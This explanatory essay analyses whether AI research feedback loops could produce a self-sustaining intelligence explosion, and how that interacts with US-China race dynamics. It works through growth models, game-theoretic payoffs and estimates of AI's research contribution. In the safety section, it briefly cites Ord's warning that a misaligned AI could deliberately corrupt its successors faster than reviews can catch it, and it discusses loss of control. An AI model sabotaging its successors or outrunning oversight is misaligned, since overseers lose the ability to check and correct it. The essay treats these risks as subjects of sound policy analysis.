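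Improvements in algorithmic efficiency affect later improvements through two feedback loops. In the direct loop, past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find, regardless of who is looking. In the capability loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find further improvements. The strength of the capability loop is the product of two effects: how much better algorithms improve models, and how much better models speed up the search for algorithms. If either effect is weak, the whole loop is weaker. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one.

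Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5. Suppose also that a 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.6%, and that a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of new improvements by 0.7%. The capability loop then has a strength of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, the total is 0.92, and progress fades if nobody adds people or chips. If models become more useful to researchers, so that the 0.7 rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. (These numbers are invented. By the rough calculation of Cunningham and colleagues, the real feedback is still below the threshold.)

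Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition, though people often treat it as the moment when a runaway would begin. A developer could meet the condition while its engineers still did much of the work, or could automate everything and still fall short if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

The links can also weaken as AI improves, if research runs short of something that AI can't replace:

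- **People.** AI agents might write and run experiments well but have poor judgement about which experiments are worth running. Human researchers would then limit the pace.
- **Experimental compute.** Researchers have to try most ideas on chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A thousand AI researchers who shared the chips that used to serve a hundred people might spend most of their time waiting.
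- **Data.** Some researchers argue that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Others find that better algorithms mostly reduce the need for data, in which case a shortage would matter less.

Everyone in this debate agrees that research needs these inputs, but they disagree about how well additional AI can make up for a shortage of them. A developer without rivals would face the same shortages as one with rivals.

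### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat research labour as a single quantity. Under such models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and includes doing those tasks better. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

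Suppose first that only efficiency improves. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and every task is indispensable, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%. They can do those tasks ten times as fast as before, but research overall can't speed up by more than that, even with unlimited AI labour. The ceiling is higher if more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. With Tadepalli's baseline value for this substitution, research could go up to about 370 times as fast, which is a very loose limit.

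Now suppose that only capability improves. A developer has 500 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. Teaching the AI to do new tasks spreads those 1,000 over more of the work, but the developer never has more than the equivalent of 1,500 researchers. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows.

In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if efficiency and the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks both more than double each time the total amount of research doubles. Those tasks never have to disappear, but their share has to keep shrinking. Tadepalli thinks efficiency is more likely to fall short.

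The model leaves out experimental compute, so it could easily overestimate acceleration. It could also underestimate it, because it would count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency on one task. Such an AI might speed up progress more than any other development.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The capability loop only needs AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI progress. They think AI research could accelerate while medicine, law and teaching change little, and that this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field. Progress would be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in software and parts of mathematics.

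However, broad capabilities may not lag behind narrow ones. A narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores could, for instance, discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

AI will probably also be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to $50.5 million. This looks like a runaway process for a while, but it can never more than halve the total, because the first process still costs $50 million. Some processes also have natural limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches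 50% of the chip's potential, better code can at most double its performance.

### When AI pays for its own chips

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips. In practice, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies spend on chips and data that make the AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that this loop is already operating inside individual companies.

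In the invented example above, the direct loop of 0.5 left a gap of 0.5, and the capability loop of 0.42 filled 84% of it. The economic loop could fill the rest. If a 1% rise in capabilities raises revenue by 0.3%, spending on chips and data rises in proportion, and 1% more of both raises capabilities by 0.8%, then the economic loop adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The formula of Cunningham and colleagues adds the two shares, giving 0.84 + 0.24 = 1.08, which is above 1, so the acceleration sustains itself even before counting the extra chips for experiments. A large enough economic loop could sustain acceleration without any improvement in algorithms, but probably more slowly, since companies can change code faster than they can build data centres.

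Whether the economic loop is a runaway, in the sense of self-sustaining acceleration, depends on whether AI's own earnings pay for the chips, because investors' money comes from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers fund most of their spending from investment rather than revenue. Some of that money presumably comes from investors who want to back the winner of a race. This makes the economic loop the hardest part of the runaway story to separate from rivalry.

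### Delay and the end of the runway

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, gives a formula for the reproduction number. The formula multiplies the gain in research productivity from a small step in AI's research ability by the share of that gain that reaches the next model, then divides by how much harder the step makes further progress. Suppose a step could make research 6% more productive, half of that gain survives testing, training and deployment, and the step makes further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5, so the effects of a gain grow from one model to the next.

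The share that gets through is different from the degree of automation. It can be high in a laboratory where people review everything, if they are quick and accurate, and low in a fully autonomous one if most of its output fails testing.

More staff, money and chips don't change the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model. They speed up gains but also use up the easy improvements faster, and the two effects cancel. A developer can therefore progress very quickly without being in a runaway process, or be in one for some time before anyone can see it.

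A gain also cannot help with research until the next model is ready. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of a gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5² = 2.25 a year, however much the developer spends. With a three-month cycle, the limit is 1.5⁴, or about 5.

The runaway can also end by itself. Burtsev assumes that any given approach to AI has a frontier, a level of ability it can't exceed, and that progress becomes harder without limit as AI approaches it. If the gain from each step stays bounded, the reproduction number must eventually fall below one. A new architecture or training method could raise the frontier and start another runaway phase.

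He illustrates this with scenarios that differ only in the size of the gain. In all of them, AGI lies halfway to the frontier, superintelligence lies four-fifths of the way, and each gain takes six months to feed back into development. He sets the speed of progress so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts.

| Scenario | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
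|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the gains and nobody has measured them, so these aren't forecasts, but the pattern is still informative. Even feedback that never comes close to a runaway brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. Stronger feedback shortens the time after AGI far more than the time before it. A temporary runaway isn't necessarily mild, since in the rapid transition the reproduction number stays above one until AI has passed superintelligence.

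### Why infinity needs shorter and shorter loops

In the growth law with *E* = 1.5, *A* becomes infinite after two years partly because every improvement feeds back instantly. Ord asks what happens when each trip around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If each trip takes a year and adds *A*² to *A*, which is a feedback strength of two, *A* grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. *A* is still finite at every date, because it has had a finite number of finite increases. With the same feedback strength but instant feedback, *A* would become infinite after one year.

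Growth to infinity in finite time therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers and also design faster ones, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years. If the times instead shrank like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would have no limit and *A* would never become infinite. The size of each improvement hardly matters by comparison, since adding 1 to *A* on every trip is enough if the trips shorten quickly enough, and no increase is large enough if they don't.

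Ord thinks generation times will stop shrinking well before they reach zero. A loop in which AI rewrites the software around a model may take seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that the self-sustaining acceleration would last only while AI was shortening the loops. Growth would then become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and finally level off near some limit.

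Even if AI did nothing but make research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and Ord thinks this would bring many of the same dangers. He also doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity.

A more awkward problem with the whole approach is that acceleration can depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs improve at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent improve exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by measuring efficiency in computing power, which has natural units. The units of capability cancel out when they multiply the two links of the capability loop. Claims that "intelligence" itself is accelerating are still open to this problem.

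### Safety work at a developer with no rivals

If the runaway view is right, safety work can fall behind even if developers aren't competing. Suppose a thorough safety review takes three months. A developer that produces one generation of models a year can finish each review nine months before the next generation arrives. If research done by AI cuts the generation time to one month, the developer will have built three more generations by the time it finishes reviewing the first, and the unreviewed model will have helped to design them. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) could deliberately corrupt all its successors. He also worries that large jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

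Ord expects safety to fall behind capabilities, though this isn't obvious because AI could speed up safety research too. He thinks feedback probably speeds up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's deliberations or society's ability to respond. The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities is another reason to expect this, because AI helps most where results are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

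But a developer with no rivals could wait for the review. The growth models describe what happens if it keeps its human and artificial researchers at work, without explaining why it would. This is the biggest gap in the runaway view's explanation of why AI development is going so fast, and rivalry is one thing that could fill it.

Faster progress might also fill some of the gap. The lone firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model stops once the hazard exceeds the percentage that another month would add to its profits. If AI research made each month's progress worth more, the firm would continue for longer, as would a firm defending its market share. But faster progress would probably also raise the hazard, so the firm could stop either later or sooner.

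### What ending the rivalry would change

If rivalry ended and developers put in half as much effort, the growth law would become *dA/dt* = ½*A*^*E*. With *E* = 1.5, *A* would become infinite after four years instead of two. The feedback would be just as strong, so ending the rivalry would delay the runaway but not prevent it. The two extra years could still be very valuable if people used them well.

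Rivalry could affect the feedback indirectly. A developer that no longer feared being overtaken might insist that people understand each AI-designed change before using it. In the example with a reproduction number of 1.5, this might reduce the share of gains that reach the next model from 50% to 30%. The number would then fall to 0.9 and the runaway would end. So rivalry could matter even if the runaway view is true, and even apart from what developers learn from one another. But the absence of rivals wouldn't end the runaway unless the remaining developer chose to hold its AI back.

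On the runaway view, once the feedback was strong enough, a developer would keep accelerating even if all its competitors had stopped. Its safety work would also fall further behind as AI took over more of the research, no matter how large its lead over its nearest rival had been.

The runaway view also favours rules that apply to the feedback loop itself, since these would restrain even a lone developer. Ord suggests limiting how much capabilities may increase in a month, requiring pauses at set levels, banning some forms of self-improvement, and making developers report their generation times. Tadepalli proposes capping efficiency gains at one doubling for each doubling of the research done so far. In his model, this rules out a self-sustaining acceleration however fast capability improves. A regulator would have to know how fast efficiency is improving to enforce the cap, and current estimates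 of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

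## Views that combine the two pictures or reject both

The runaway view doesn't explain why a developer with time to check its work would press on regardless. Perhaps it doesn't stop because the first developer to reach self-sustaining acceleration could use it to dominate everyone else. If so, each developer has a strong reason to get there first, and a stronger runaway would make the race fiercer. Several influential writers hold this combined view. Others think that it defeats itself, that AI will spread like electricity and leave nothing to win, or that developers are racing against their own interests.

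### The race to the threshold

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. He expects AI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then make a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade.

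Aschenbrenner's model for the result is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence packs ten years of progress into one, a lead of two or three years would open the same gap. He thinks a country with that lead could probably destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles.

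The argument centres on the decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014. Mateusz, who analysed the argument for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing seldom use the term but thinks they are all talking about the same thing. Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies.

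A runaway process matters to an arms race because it turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. A developer that is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could decide the race in a fast enough intelligence explosion.

A self-reinforcing process would not necessarily let the leader win for good. A rival six months behind will have today's leading capability in six months, unless the leader has used the time to stop the rival. The lead becomes uncatchable only if it grows in time as well as in capability, or if the leader is able and willing to use its advantage against the rival, for instance by disabling the rival's data centres. Aschenbrenner hopes for a gentler outcome. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he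 wants it to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

Aschenbrenner also argues that winning is the way to be safe. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind by doing the same. He finds the hope of a treaty "fanciful" because the advantage from cheating would be too great. When the Cold War powers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so building a few more in secret would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret crash programme would upset the balance of power.

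This is a good argument for having a long lead, but a weaker one for trying to get one, because the follower can speed up too. The attempt then ends in the neck-and-neck race that Aschenbrenner considers the most dangerous outcome.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the assumptions behind such a project and try to show that they count against it. Their argument runs as follows:

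1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States understand this, and they put their own survival first.
3. A rival that sees the project nearing completion therefore has reason to attack it before it succeeds.
4. An advantage this large requires a very rapid jump in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. A rapid jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat every military would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.
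5. The few people who control the system would dominate their own country as well as its rivals.
6. Racing therefore endangers the survival of the states that race and, in the American case, the democracy that advocates of racing want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around the danger of war, and they find a problem with each. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Rivals might think they could still win, but only if the race were close, and then nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security would stop rivals from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

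This is a problem for the long lead that Aschenbrenner wants. A long lead makes loss of control less likely because it leaves time for safety work, but it also makes war more likely, because a rival that expects to lose has the most to gain from an attack. Aschenbrenner concedes in his essay that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", and his deal is partly meant to give China a better option than attacking.

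The fourth premise is probably too strong. A leader could pull away over a year or two rather than overnight, which would leave a little time to work on control.

The first premise might be false. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that AGI will let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, winning the race would bring no decisive advantage. A rival's fear of one could still start a war, because, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe the technology can do.

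Advocates of racing can accept all these dangers and still reply that holding back is worse. In an example that Katzke and Futerman themselves give, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will and that this will end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would then choose to build.

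Changing this reply's numbers could easily undo its conclusion, though listing more dangers in general terms probably would not. The 10% covers only loss of control, so adding ten percentage points for war or a coup would make the two options equally bad. They would also be equally bad if the whole 20% were Chinese domination and the United States considered that half as bad as extinction. Most importantly, the 20% could fall if the United States held back. Katzke and Futerman expect it to, because a China that understood the danger would prefer that neither country built. Aschenbrenner instead expects an all-out Chinese effort once China's leaders see what is at stake. In early 2025 Mateusz found that the Chinese government seemed mostly interested in particular applications of AI and had stated no clear view on seeking this kind of dominance. That is some evidence against the view that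 China would have raced whatever the United States did, but an American project could have changed the government's mind.

### Alexander's dilemma

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that nobody won a race for electricity. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. The same is true of cars and computers, and of AI too, if it is a technology of this kind.

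Alexander thinks AI has a single decisive threshold only if it can improve itself so fast that a six-month lead could give China fusion power and starships overnight. But then nobody would have time to debug the system at each level before it reached the next. The winner would almost certainly lose control of it, so keeping AI aligned with its developers' intentions would matter far more than who was first. Alexander is arguing against people who dismiss alignment because they see AI as just another technology, yet refuse any delay because they consider the race too important.

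He adds that even if the system stayed under control, it would hardly matter who had won, because there would be so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live as they liked. This is much less convincing than the rest of his essay because it relies on the goodwill of a ruler nobody could remove. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with an obedient robot police force would rule forever.

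The dilemma also leaves out the cases between electricity and an overnight explosion. Alexander touches on them when he allows that AI might tip the balance of "a badly timed war". He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons was brief but enough to win the Second World War. If AI made military research three times as fast, a two-year lead would equal six years of ordinary progress, which might decide a close war. If AI made it ten times as fast, the same lead would equal 20 years, roughly the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. Neither case requires an overnight explosion or a permanent lead.

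In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch base their case for fast American AI development on this kind of temporary lead. They distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite: it has a finish line, the winner stays the winner, and it doesn't matter who was ahead halfway. The naval race before 1914 was indefinite. Neither Britain nor Germany could gain an irreversible edge, but each had to worry about being behind at any given moment. They think AI is like the naval race, and that if China drew level with the United States and didn't expect this to last, its leaders might decide it was their only chance to take Taiwan.

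But the now-or-never pressure can also come from falling behind. Prasad and Welch mention that Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they expected to become more dependent on it over time. A steadily growing American lead in AI could put China in the same position, so Prasad and Welch's advice might cause the war they want to deter.

The middle case is an exception to Alexander's dilemma, but it doesn't justify much recklessness. If falling behind for two years added one percentage point to the chance of a disastrous war, hurrying would be worthwhile only if it added less than a point to the chance of an equally bad accident. That could justify spending more on research and protecting it from theft, but it seems unlikely to justify abandoning safety tests, especially since progress in the middle case is slow enough to allow time for them.

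### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), writing for the website Lawfare, argue that the AI competition between the United States and China offers nothing lasting to win. They point out that the space race ended with the Moon landing, whereas AI has no equivalent point at which one side has won. A country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk of winning should say so if they mean one of these things.

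They also argue that knowledge leaks, so the leader's progress helps its competitors advance too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it had built it. But the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Companies also publish their research, hire one another's staff and train their models on the outputs of rival models. These are all spillovers, in which one developer's improvement makes another more capable. If half of every advance leaks to competitors, ten units of American progress widen the gap by only five.

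Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the work takes huge investment and practical knowledge that is hard to copy. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers and public access to models. This seems only half right, since algorithms spread easily but the chips that run them are made with those same chipmaking machines.

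Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement could produce a durable lead, but only if growth were exponential. They expect diminishing returns, and think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. However, exponential growth isn't quite the right test. If two developers both double their capability every year, the follower stays the same number of months behind and the leader stays ahead by the same multiple. A follower that starts to self-improve doesn't close the gap unless the leader slows down or its advances leak. Arbel and Tokson's argument therefore depends on leaks and on shortages of inputs such as chips and electricity, which would slow the leader.

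The lack of a finish line also doesn't show that there is no arms race, since the naval race before 1914 had none either. Arbel and Tokson themselves worry that talk of a race creates one, because each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. They argue more convincingly that a temporary American lead is worth having, but that governments should weigh it against safety, as they do for cars or prescription drugs.

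### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both pictures more thoroughly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of changing how people and organisations work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

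Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out a runaway in AI methods, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They think a runaway would matter less than people suppose, because most of AI's benefits and risks come from putting it to use. Self-driving cars, for example, improved through a feedback loop in which better cars could drive in more places and collect more data, but this took over two decades because going faster would have been unsafe.

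"AI as Normal Technology" treats arms races between companies as an old problem with known solutions. Mining, steamboat and meatpacking firms once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them pay for the harm. In self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper also sees no straightforward reason for countries to race at the expense of safety, because a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly harms itself, and it notes that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power.

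This argument works well for hospitals and cars, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where a lead of a year or two would matter most. Slow adoption in the wider economy also does little to slow the feedback loop inside an AI company, because the company only has to change how its own researchers work. Their view therefore answers claims about sudden economic change much better than it answers Aschenbrenner.

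Kapoor and Narayanan have since separated two arguments that readers tended to confuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but not its misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They favour what they call resilience, such as paying people to find security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA, over attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. They argue that other countries can match the most advanced systems within months, so trying to stop AI from spreading would delay it by at most a few months.

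They treat a lead of a few months as a small gain, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks it could decide who runs the world. Both could be right about how long a lead lasts and still disagree about how much it matters, because that depends on how much AI improves in that time.

### Racing against one's own interest

Grace used a thin-ice comparison in TIME to suggest that racers may be acting against their own interest. More recently, she compared them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She asks whether other cities doing this is reason enough to pull the biggest horse into your own town square. If it isn't, developers can't use the race to justify endangering other people, or to dismiss coordination on the grounds that their rivals have too much to gain.

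Whether she is right depends on the payoffs. She sets some out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where two players each have possessions worth 10 and can build AI at a cost of 1. If either builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed. If it isn't, a player that built alone takes everything the other has. The payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
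|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

A player that builds alone loses 1 for building, then gains 10 if the world survives or loses 10 if it doesn't, which has probability *p*. Its expected payoff is −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*. A player that holds back while its rival builds loses 10 whether or not the world survives. When *p* is below 45%, building is always better, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, as in a stag hunt. Holding back is always better only when *p* is above 90%.

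On these numbers, most people would have to favor racing. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. But in the model, losing to a rival is exactly as bad as the end of the world, and a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Suppose instead that losing is worth −2, winning is worth 2, and the risk is 10% if one player builds but 20% if both do, because they hurry. If the rival builds, holding back is worth 0.1 × −10 + 0.9 × −2 = −2.8, and building is worth −1 − 0.2 × 10 = −3. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth −1 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2, compared with 0 for holding back. Building is now the worse choice whatever the rival does, at a level of risk that many researchers accept.

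Grace is therefore right if coming second is a modest loss and each additional racer makes disaster noticeably more likely. She is also more likely to be right if one side's safety work helps the other. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts all its effort into speed, and a player that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of coming first. The player should still choose safety, because half of its safety work carries over to the opponent, and Grace values a safer win by the opponent more than a reckless win by the player.

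The answer can also differ between a country and the people building its AI. Most people would lose little if Meta beat Microsoft, as Grace says, but the researchers and investors involved might lose fame and a fortune. Most of the danger they create falls on other people, so they could be acting in their own interest. If so, better information about the danger wouldn't be enough to stop them.

Where speed is a mistake, slowing down might not need a treaty. Grace observes that people eat very little sand because almost nobody gains by eating it. But this requires developers to agree about the danger, and they don't. With the payoffs in the table, a developer that puts the risk at 20% will build whatever the other does. One that puts it at 80% would much prefer that both hold back, but it will build too because the first will.

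## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

If AI contributes enough to its own research, Aschenbrenner could be right that a few months' lead would decide everything, but Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity looks much more plausible if AI contributes little. Researchers could find out by measuring AI's contribution, but so far they have measured only parts of it.

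The main difficulty is that rivalry and feedback can produce the same curve. Companies that fear losing buy more chips and hire more researchers, their models improve faster, and on a chart this looks like a runaway. With inputs included, the growth law becomes:

*dA/dt* = *L* × *A*^*E*

Here *L* stands for people, chips and whatever else money buys, and *E* is still the feedback strength. The growth rate of *A* then changes at a rate equal to the growth rate of *L* plus (*E* − 1) times the growth rate of *A*. Suppose two developers' algorithms are both becoming three times as efficient each year, which is a continuous growth rate of about 110%:

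| | Weak feedback, growing inputs | Strong feedback, fixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Growth of inputs | 110% a year | 0% |
| Change in the growth rate now | 110 − 55 = +55% a year | 0 + 55 = +55% a year |
| Change if inputs stay fixed from now on | −55% a year | +55% a year |

Both developers are equally fast and are speeding up equally quickly, so their results alone can't distinguish them. Fast progress therefore doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Self-sustaining acceleration can also be slow at first. A developer with a feedback strength of 1.5, fixed inputs and growth of only 10% a year would take ten years to double its growth rate, and would look slow for most of that time. The test is whether the growth rate still rises when people, chips and money stay fixed.

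In reality none of them has stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. This growth can make the feedback look stronger than it is, while pauses can make it look weaker. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at "a real competitive cost". A dip in its progress that autumn would not be evidence of weak feedback.

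### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues try to get around this by estimating each link of the loop separately. They combine human researchers, AI agents and the chips used for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that effort from AI improves algorithms in the same way as effort from people. Past data on human research can then stand in for research by AI. The acceleration is self-sustaining if three terms multiply to more than one:

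| Term | What it measures | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | The percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% of extra research effort | Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year | 1 |
| Capability response | The points that better algorithms add on the Epoch Capabilities Index | The slope of models' scores against their training compute | 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency |
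| Research response | The percentage by which one more index point raises research effort | Almost none | Unknown |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year, which means efficiency triples. Research effort, measured in staff and chips used for experiments, has also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

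To estimate the capability response, Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency improves a model as much as doubling training compute. They can then use the relationship between training compute and index scores, which has been close to a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale. Increasing compute by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points, so tripling it adds about 7.

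Nobody has measured the research response, *r*, so they work out how large it would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. The product 1 × 6.5 × *r* exceeds one when *r* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

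At exactly this threshold, each point gained on the index leads to one more. The first point raises research effort by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. That extra efficiency adds 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1 point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure from the period since coding agents arrived. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points brought a fourfold gain, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold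 (1.15^16).

With a research response of 9%, one point leads to only about 0.6 of another (0.09 × 6.5). In the earlier terms, the capability loop fills about 60% of the gap that the direct loop leaves. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not in self-sustaining acceleration now, but that the loop is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

### How easily the answer could change

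Both numbers are very uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and the threshold depends on which of them is right. The reported fourfold gain is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR put their own gains at 1.4- to twofold. Putting other published figures into the formula, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives these products, where anything above one is self-sustaining:

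| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per index point | Product with a fourfold gain since February 2025 | Product with a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Most combinations of estimates put the feedback well below one, the threshold at which it sustains itself, but the highest estimate of algorithmic progress puts it above one if the engineers' own figure is right. So the calibration makes it look unlikely, but not impossible, that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

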